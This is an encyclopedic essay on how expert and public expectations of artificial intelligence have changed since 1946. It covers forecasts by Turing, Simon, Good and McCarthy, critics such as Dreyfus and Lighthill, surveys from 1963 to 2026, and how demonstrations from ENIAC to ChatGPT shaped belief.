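# Expert and public expectations of artificial intelligence since 1946, and how demonstrations have changed them

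## Expectations, demonstrations and the evidence about them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do tasks for which people need intelligence. Its founders named the field in 1955, when they were seeking money for a summer workshop, but arguments about thinking machines had begun a decade earlier with the first electronic computers. Since then, researchers and the public have often differed about what machines would soon be able to do, and both groups have changed their views. Both have also watched many demonstrations, from a translating computer in 1954 to the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and the mathematical proofs of 2026. It is hard to establish how much these demonstrations changed expectations, and whose.

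A feasibility expectation is a belief about whether and by when a machine will be able to do a stated task. A timeline is the date or spread of dates by which someone expects AI to have a stated capability.

### Four questions that people run together

Disputes about AI often shift between four questions: whether any machine could ever do a task, whether one will do it soon, whether one already does it, and whether such a machine would change the economy. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a 1961 panel at which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, blamed many of the quarrels among computer scientists on this kind of confusion. Some were talking about the computers then in use, some about experimental programs, and some about later generations of machines. Shannon held, without giving a date, that if the brain is a machine, a computer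 with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation might run very slowly, and someone would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do.

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work a man can do. By 1980 they were still far from this. In the same passage, Simon made a separate economic forecast that people would keep the jobs in which their relative advantage was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. People did keep those jobs, but he deserves only partial credit because in 1980 they still held most of the other jobs too. Muehlhauser points out that the technical forecast is famous and the economic one is not, which makes Simon look more extreme than he was.

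The confusion continued after Simon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outdo them within five years. Nine years later, Gary Marcus replied in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* that he knew of no radiologist whom AI had replaced. That is a fair answer about employment, but it leaves open whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, which was the subject of Hinton's five-year forecast.

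Keeping the questions separate can also show where two groups differ. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic compared the views of 1,334 of its staff with those of 10,980 US adults. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought that AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten of the staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought that AI would never manage it, a view that almost nobody at Anthropic shared.

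Survey designers try to make the question precise by defining its terms. The research group AI Impacts, which polls AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." It counted a narrower task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. The same survey asked other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated.

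Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, and its definition varies between studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding definition: a system on sale to customers that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The cost limit makes this definition partly economic, as "more cheaply" does in the definition of HLMI.

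METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the longest horizon at 80% success as 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate.

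### Experts, insiders, superforecasters and the public

An expert, in the broad sense, is someone who does AI research or works professionally on AI, but studies define the group differently. AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading outlets for AI research in 2022, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those it reached. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also includes industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, many of whom would not have qualified for the AI Impacts survey. When two surveys of "experts" disagree, one of the first things to check is whom each survey counted as an expert.

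Insiders are experts whose employers build the most capable models. They often try those models before release, so they know things that outsiders do not. They also work for companies whose value depends on high expectations of AI. Early access and company interest may both shape their forecasts, and readers can't tell from a survey answer which one did. Anthropic's poll covered its employees in general, a wider group than insiders as defined here.

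Superforecasters are people chosen for a record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. The label comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011. As *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers put the top 2% of their volunteers into teams, which beat even the intelligence agencies' own analysts. Superforecasters can earn such a record without knowing about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, concedes that its respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, but defends asking them because they know the technology and how it has progressed. Neither group is obviously more credible than the other.

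"The public" is the hardest of the four terms to define. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults from a standing panel, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points; for years it lent tablets to panel members who had no internet at home. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, used "general public" to mean 500 people recruited through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Such a group is a reasonable benchmark of untrained forecasters but poor evidence of what a country thinks.

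### Four forms of demonstration

A demonstration shows a working system to an audience so they can judge what the technology can do. What the audience can safely conclude depends mostly on who chooses the task and who can check the result.

The presenters of a staged demonstration choose what the audience sees. In February 1946 the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer it had built for the US Army. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, describes what the reporters saw. The mathematician Arthur Burks announced that he would add 5,000 numbers together and pressed a button, and the machine finished in a second. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, when the shell would have taken 30 to land. These results were real, but the organizers had picked arithmetic, which their machine did best, and the newspapers went on to write about an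 electronic brain.

A staged demonstration can also hide how narrow a system is. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT, held a typed conversation about toy blocks on a simulated table, and textbooks reprinted the dialogue for decades. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Winograd later admitted he had carefully scripted the dialogue. The program never worked reliably, even within its simulated world.

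In a contest against a known opponent, presenters lose part of their control over what the audience sees. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, spectators could judge how well the program played without understanding how it worked, because they already knew how good Kasparov was. The win was weaker evidence of ability at anything other than chess. Some of the first AI researchers had believed that explaining great chess would explain human intelligence, and a spectator could easily make the same assumption.

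When anyone can try a system, as with ChatGPT, users bring their own tasks and run into failures that no presenter would have shown them. But each user sees only a small sample of its output, and people who ask about things they don't know may be unable to tell a right answer from a fluent wrong one.

Results that others can check require the least trust. Mathematicians or a proof-checking program can check a machine's mathematical proof afterward, so nobody needs to watch the machine find it. But the proof doesn't show how many other problems the system failed on or how much help it had.

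Some famous cases fit none of these forms well. In the 1980s the standard showpiece was XCON, a program that turned customers' computer orders into factory plans at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Most people who heard of XCON never saw it run, but read that it and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year.

### The changing mood

Evidence about past attitudes is uneven. Muehlhauser knows of no survey of experts before 1972, and of none about human-level AI between then and 2005, so their views survive mostly in published writing. Much of the early evidence about the public is press coverage and anecdote. Early computer-age cartoons joked about electronic brains taking over the office, and according to Penn State, the business-machine industry felt it had to respond with a public relations campaign and testimony before Congress.

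In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the journalist Mitchell Waldrop describes a cross-section of the public he had just met at a seminar during the boom years. Most of them did not distinguish AI from computers in general, and their fears seemed to him as exaggerated as their hopes. A single seminar is weak evidence of what the wider public expected.

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz collected more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from the New York Times of 1986 to 2016 and paid people to rate them. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. When Pew asked Americans directly in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily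 life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

| Period | Prevailing expert mood | Prevailing public mood | Landmark demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–55 | Divided over the value of electronic computers; some object to the word "brain" | Awe, with worry about jobs | ENIAC, 1946 |
| 1956–73 | Leading founders expect general machine intelligence within decades | Fascination and unease in press and film | SHRDLU, 1971 |
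| 1974–79 | Caution about general intelligence, in a growing field | Little direct evidence | Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections |
| 1980–87 | Commercial excitement; unease among senior researchers | High hopes and strong fears about computers | XCON |
| 1988–2011 | Low confidence; much work continues under other names | Little press attention until 2009, mostly hopeful | Deep Blue, 1997 |
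| 2012–22 | Confidence returns with deep learning (many-layered neural networks) | Rising attention; fear of losing control grows | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| 2023–26 | Timelines shorten; experts more hopeful than the public | More concern than excitement | Mathematical proofs, 2026 |

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and confidence in AI. Writers usually count two, one in the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s. The phrase was already in use at the height of the boom before the second. In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale used it for a worst case in which startups fail, government programs collapse and researchers hurriedly rename their projects (McDermott et al.). He thought this unlikely, but much of it then happened. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle. Companies that had bought expert systems, programs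 that apply rules taken from human specialists, found that they had to hire new specialists to maintain the systems.

Whether AI had a winter in the 1970s is disputed. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh counts 1,241 members of the main American interest group for AI in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. He suspects that the funding cuts fell on a few elite laboratories, whose people later wrote the memoirs. But membership figures measure interest in the field, not what members expected from it. In Muehlhauser's reading, most researchers had realized by the early to mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be. The field could have grown while its ambitions shrank, which would be consistent with both accounts.

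### Why the kinds of evidence differ

Old quotations survive because somebody found them worth repeating. Most early AI papers gave no timeline, and Muehlhauser suspects that skeptics had less reason than enthusiasts to publish one. About 70% of the 65 forecasts in the collection he examined came from three groups of people. Some quotations may not be genuine. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, denied making the best-known forecast that Life magazine attributed to him in 1970.

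Polls reach people who never publish anything, but answers can change with the wording of a question, which is called a framing effect. AI Impacts found a large one in its 2023 survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of full automation of labor (FAOL) only by 2116. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation could be automated, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The survey put it 69 years later, which suggests that many respondents had no settled timeline.

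Comparing opinion before and after a demonstration doesn't isolate its effect, because other things change at the same time. Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise in AI coverage from 2009 is unclear, because it followed both a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of worried computer scientists. Surveys of experts have the same problem. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which AI Impacts' respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but AI Impacts also recruited from twice as many outlets for the second.

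Press studies also leave a gap between what newspapers printed and what readers believed. Martin argues that the ENIAC headlines shaped public ideas about computers for decades, but she draws on 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles, mostly just their headlines, and has no data on public opinion.

Experiments can separate the effect of a demonstration from other causes because researchers decide at random who sees it. But they are less realistic than public demonstrations. Many are small, and participants typically look at a short clip or a handful of outputs and answer questions a few minutes later, without the news coverage and arguments with friends that surround a real event. Opinions that change under these conditions may change back within a week.

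## What researchers wrote about AI's prospects, 1950 to 2012

People usually quote early AI forecasts as single sentences. In the original texts, the researchers attached conditions, and sometimes a second forecast, that change the meaning of the quoted sentence.

Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who first described a universal computer, set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a billion digits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.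 He called these beliefs conjectures and saw no harm in publishing conjectures if the author keeps them apart from proved facts.

Two years later he gave a much longer estimate for a much harder test. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he told BBC listeners in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts are compatible, but someone who remembers only that Turing expected a machine to pass his test by 2000 would conclude that he had moved his forecast back by half a century.

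Turing also suggested that people doubted him because they had seen thousands of machines, each ugly, limited and useless for any purpose but its own, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. If he was right, people's expectations depended on the machines they had seen, and a new kind of machine could change them.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, which Simon delivered as a speech on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. They predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it; that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth prediction was that most theories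 in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. The last clause is often omitted, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the prediction in full. They add that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length the evidence behind these predictions. Computers had so far handled well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but most of an executive's decisions are not like that. Simon and his colleagues had begun to program heuristics, rules of thumb for problems that have no such procedure, and he thought the main obstacle was being overcome. He warned the audience that working examples were "still very few." His list included a program that had learned to tell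 an O from an A, the theorem prover that he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, a fair checkers player, a computer that designed small electric motors, and another that composed music in the style of Palestrina. None of these was close to world-champion level, so meeting the ten-year deadline depended almost entirely on the field progressing as fast as it had begun.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reports that in a 1994 interview Simon counted all his predictions as fulfilled except the one about chess, which he said was off by only a factor of four. Deep Blue's victory three years later made that figure exact, because it came forty years after Simon had predicted it would take ten. Simon had room to count the other three predictions as fulfilled because they contain words like "important," "considerable" and "most," whereas a chess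 championship has a definite result.

Writers usually quote Herbert Simon's 1960 sentence about "any work that a man can do" without its first word, "Technologically," or the economic forecast that follows it. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes it this way and also dates it to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

The two forecasts are compatible because of comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. Langlois quotes an example from another of Simon's 1960 essays. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, a firm will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are faster at both jobs. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had similarly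 argued that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between man and computer would depend less on feasibility than on economics.

The context shows that Simon did not predict mass unemployment. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had anything like human-level machines in mind, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many areas, although that advantage is only relative.

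In Simon's example, stenographers keep their jobs even though the computer is a hundred times faster. But his technical forecast in the same essay was as bold as its critics believe. He expected that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He also wrote that it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving within ten years, though he thought eyes, hands and legs would take longer.

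### Dates that moved and a date refused

Muehlhauser collected the predictions of I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would start to transform science in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine," one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. That central date was 16 years later than the one he had given in 1962.

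Good offered little support for any of these numbers and introduced the 1962 guess with "for what it is worth." He argued that the hard part would be matching a small lizard, and that after that, a machine with the potential of a human baby would only be a matter of expense. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good (1962) expected these machines to cause unemployment and overpopulation, and then to advise people on how to deal with these problems.

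Marvin Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his and his readers' lifetime. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Neither forecast had come true when he died in 2016, but both were far more cautious than the forecast of three to eight years that Life attributed to him in 1970.

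In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts, but he wanted readers to think about the years before then. He was impressed by a program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider inferred that this left five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500."

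In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as looking things up and plotting graphs. Computers could take over much of that work without being intelligent. In 1960 he imagined that in ten or fifteen years people would use leased lines to reach a network of shared computing centers, and by 1970 American researchers had begun to build one. Knowing what the parts of such a network would be helped him forecast it.

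John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, eventually refused to give a date for achieving it. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But in 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project," with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. Muehlhauser, who traced these remarks, found no published version from before 1977 and suspects that in the early years McCarthy was about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky.

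### The critics

Some of the doubters were eminent scientists. At the 1961 panel where Shannon tried to sort out his colleagues' disagreements, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his picture was static and partly obsolete. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?" He admitted that he was no expert on computers, but he remained unconvinced.

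Shannon thought that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, one whose individual components had no easily described function. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time. He thought machines that might take over were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. Muehlhauser finds these expectations reasonable even in hindsight.

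The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough attack in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that work on translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had each begun with quick successes and then stalled. He blamed a shared assumption that people think by applying explicit rules to separate pieces of data. In his account, a good chess player sees which part of the board matters before working through any moves, and a listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means. Programs instead had to search through more possibilities than they could handle.

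AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus, according to Muehlhauser, and when they did, they often misrepresented what he had written. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, which was true in 1965, but many readers took it as a prediction. In 1967 an MIT program beat him at chess.

Muehlhauser expected to side with the report's opponents, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. That judgment depends on what Dreyfus meant when he wrote, as he often did, that a "digital computer" could not do something. Muehlhauser takes him to mean a computer running the hand-written symbolic rules of the time, while Langlois, citing a later edition of Dreyfus's book, takes him to mean that computers will never do what brains do. Neural networks running on digital computers have since learned to recognize images and handle ambiguous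 sentences. This refutes the claim as Langlois reads it but supports it as Muehlhauser does, because nobody wrote the networks' rules by hand.

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube also attacked AI, arguing mainly that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, rules out machine intelligence. Turing had answered that argument in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had shown human minds to be free of the same limits. A reader in the 1960s would have had to study the two critics' arguments to know which one to trust, though the choice is easy in hindsight. Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of reading he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, and that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

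James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He divided it into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle category, mostly robots, that was supposed to connect them. He thought well of the first two but found the third disappointing. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. As a problem grows, the number of possibilities to search grows so fast that a method that works in a simplified setting fails in a real one. McCarthy replied that Lighthill's three categories left out AI itself, the study of intelligence in its own right.

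Researchers' memories support Lighthill on the combinatorial explosion. Danny Hillis found MIT's laboratory growing rapidly when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When he joined a few years later, he recalled, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that," and the methods did not seem to work on larger problems. Lighthill's report led the British government to end support for AI at all but two universities. The report was less accurate about where the field was going, since by Haigh's count the main American interest group for AI nearly tripled its membership over the next five years.

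### Narrower promises in the 1980s

Many researchers concluded from the 1970s that they should attempt less. Nils Nilsson, who had worked in the field since the 1960s, later wrote that AI turned from general problem solvers to expert programs partly because general systems had proved very hard to build. An expert system needed only the rules of one specialty, and a company could measure how much the system saved. By the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, with estimated savings of $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. This was a good return on software, but it had little to do with general intelligence. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

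Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about products like these. A 1982 article in Fortune magazine began by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard even simple programs were to build, and it warned against assuming that a first success was a first step toward such intelligence. Two years later the same writer reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, another senior researcher, thought expert systems were mostly 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Muehlhauser also notes that a search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. All three were based on extrapolating computing power toward estimates of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

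Japan's Fifth Generation project fits this account less well. The government announced it in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programs of their own. But all three countries' plans also included chip design and better ways of operating computers. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, how ambitious the Japanese project was depended on the standard used. It was very ambitious if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their ordinary meaning, but not much remained to be done if Simon and Newell had been right in 1957 that machines already thought, learned and created. A government could promise "intelligent" computers without committing itself to either standard.

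### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tried to replace anecdotes about AI predictions with counts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong went through these 95 alone and reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave it with a 50% chance. If a prediction was only about a weaker or a superhuman machine, he used its date unchanged. He classed 62 predictions as expert and 33, by journalists, writers and amateurs, as non-expert.

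These rules make the predictions comparable but remove their conditions. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years would become a forecast of 252 years, which he never made. Among its examples of timeline predictions, the paper gives Turing's as an AI passing the Turing test by 2000, omitting the five minutes of questioning and the 70% chance of a correct identification.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They thought the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, both to each other and to a graph of the 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else about when AI would arrive. They also rejected the popular idea that people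 predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They had reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI has had either advantage. People are also better at estimating how long known work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, because mathematicians seldom predicted when a proof would come.

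The finding that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable is weaker than it sounds, because with groups of 62 and 33, a real difference of twenty percentage points could easily go undetected. The failed predictions come from the same 95, so some of their resemblance to the rest is automatic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) questions the finding because of errors in the analysis, and adds that amateurs may sound like experts because they get their dates from experts. Two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year window, so experts did not always place AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster within that window weak evidence that experts prefer it. AI Impacts agrees that predictions bunch somewhat around twenty years but sees little sign that a bias causes this.

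The larger problem is that the predictions came largely from a few groups. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a collection that MIRI's contractors had originally assembled. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who formed around mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, and most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Searchers from other circles, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. The same objection weakens Muehlhauser's own use of the three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, since a search that missed most of the field could have missed other forecasts from those years.

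AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of the resulting bias. It estimated that people who volunteer a prediction tend to expect AI sooner than people who answer a survey, by less than a decade, and that groups selected for optimism, such as the futurists, move the median about two decades earlier. These are rough guesses, but a shift of two decades is as long as the entire wait for AI in the typical forecast from Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.

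The forecasters also meant different things by human-level AI. Kruel asked them about machines roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as a person, even if its abilities differ. Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Their dates could therefore differ by decades even if they agreed about the technology.

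Even allowing for these objections, the forecasts vary widely. Dates that differ by fifty years cannot all be nearly right, so most must be badly wrong, although their average could still be informative. Written forecasts are better evidence of what the forecasters believed than of when AI would arrive. They show what Simon thought would follow from a theorem prover and a checkers program, and how Good changed his mind. They don't show how many colleagues agreed with either man, because most researchers never published a date and nobody polled them on it until 1972.

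## What the press and early polls show about public belief, 1946 to 2016

Newspapers across the United States reported on ENIAC on February 15, 1946, the day after the press conference in Philadelphia. Their articles are some of the earliest evidence of what people outside the laboratories heard about electronic computers, but they are only indirect evidence of what people believed. The earliest survey of public attitudes that Martin cites dates from 1963.

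### How a calculator became a brain

ENIAC calculated the path of a shell for the reporters, a task whose speed anyone could appreciate. Such a path took ENIAC 20 seconds, compared with half an hour for an earlier machine and three days for people with desk calculators. The reporters did not see ENIAC's most important work, a large calculation for the hydrogen bomb in November 1945 that revealed several flaws in the proposed design.

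According to Martin, some of the best-known designers of calculating machines, including Vannevar Bush at MIT and Howard Aiken at Harvard, had thought ENIAC a foolish project that would fail and waste public money. A dramatic demonstration gave the organizers one way to answer these critics and to win public support for spending on the next machine, EDVAC.

A group photograph from that day shows the eight men responsible for ENIAC. Newspapers instead printed pictures of the machine, a huge room of wires and lights. The people in these pictures looked small and seemed to be serving the machine. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin's headline was "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein." The New York Times ran a more restrained headline, "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering."

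Martin found her clippings in the records of a lawsuit between two computer companies, Sperry Rand and Honeywell. She noted the nouns, adjectives and verbs that headline writers used for ENIAC, then formed categories from the words that recurred. Headlines presented it as a brain, a robot, a human, a calculator or a computer, and described it as fast, intelligent, infallible or conscious. She relied on headlines because earlier research had found that they attract readers and influence opinion, and that people who only scan them may get a different picture from people who read the whole article.

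Martin gives examples for each category but no counts. Of the 26 headlines from February 15 that she reprints, nine call ENIAC a brain, and three of those put the word in quotation marks. Her "brain" group also includes a headline that calls ENIAC the "Brain Child" of one of its inventors, which is not a claim that it thinks. The New York Post was joking when it told readers that ENIAC wouldn't mind the baby yet. The brain metaphor was common, but some editors knew it was a metaphor, and readers may have known too. The clippings may not be typical. The court records include the personal papers of John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, and Martin assumed the collection was representative without showing that it was.

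### The builders' denials and the industry's campaign

Many of the people who built computers rejected the comparison with a brain. The War Department cautioned reporters that ENIAC did not replace creative thinking, and ENIAC's co-inventor Mauchly told the Baltimore Sun that the machine freed scientists from the drudgery of long calculations. That October he explained to a high school student that calculating machines could do only arithmetic, not algebra, so a person had to work out the steps first. He concluded that bigger machines would make mathematical training more necessary.

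These corrections had little effect on the headlines. The British physicist Douglas Hartree tested ENIAC and described it in Nature as a calculating machine. The London Times reported on his article under the headline "An Electronic Brain." The paper printed Hartree's letter of complaint under a heading that called the term misleading. But on November 6, 1946, a British government department issued a press release calling its planned computer, the Automatic Computing Engine, a "New Automatic Brain."

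Alan Turing, who conceived that machine, objected that month to the idea that it could completely replace a human brain. He was talking about a machine then being designed, whereas his 1950 forecast was about machines fifty years away. The other builders' denials were also about existing machines, so they don't show what the builders expected in the long run. The public differed from much expert opinion mainly in believing that computers could already do more.

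The brain metaphor lasted partly because the computer consultant Edmund Berkeley used it in the title of his 1949 book, *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*. Ensmenger, in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, calls it the first popular book about the electronic computer. In 1950 Time magazine asked whether man could build a superman. A few years later Collier's asked its readers, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" and Fortune suggested that one could probably replace office workers.

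By then the "electronic brain" metaphor was a problem for companies that wanted to sell computers to offices. The industry ran a publicity campaign to persuade people that computers would not destroy their jobs, and IBM helped sponsor the romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957), supplying the equipment and trained operators. In the film, an efficiency expert installs a computer in a broadcaster's reference library, and the librarians fear for their jobs. The film portrays its computer as simpleminded. It malfunctions when a technician asks about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and someone repairs it with a bobby pin. Another of the broadcaster's computers mistakenly fires the entire research staff, the head of the network and the efficiency expert, who isn't on the payroll.

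Office workers had more reason for unease than the film suggests, but less than the magazines suggested. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, about the historian Charles Yood's research, cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies that had installed large computers. The companies laid off only nine of the 2,800 employees affected. Yood considers the figure somewhat misleading, because some companies moved workers to other departments and waited for female employees to leave when they married or had children. Workers had also watched engineers study their jobs for tasks to automate, which gave them reason for suspicion apart from any metaphor about computers.

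### What Americans told interviewers in 1963

In May 1963, interviewers questioned 3,000 people, chosen as a cross-section of the American public, for a study by Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes to technology for IBM. Lee described the results in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966 and published a technical paper in 1970. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about computers. The statements Martin quotes include claims that computers "can think like a human being thinks," that there is no limit to what they can do, and that they are "kind of strange and frightening."

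Lee looked for statements that people tended to answer in the same way and found two groups. One described the computer as a tool that helped businesses, sped up science and was important to the space program. This was the dominant view, especially among people who knew the business world, liked mechanical things or were generally optimistic. The other group described it as an awesome machine that thought for itself. Lee called the two beliefs completely independent, meaning that whether someone admired computers as tools did not predict whether he also found them uncanny. Many people felt both excitement and unease, which a poll that asked only whether they were for or against computers would not have shown.

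Lee traced the unease to the idea that a machine could perform functions people had thought belonged only to the human mind, which made them feel inferior and less unique. Fear for jobs was not the main cause, even though the magazines and the industry's campaign had concentrated on jobs. Lee also wrote that the computer industry's enthusiasm had perhaps contributed to the public's misconceptions.

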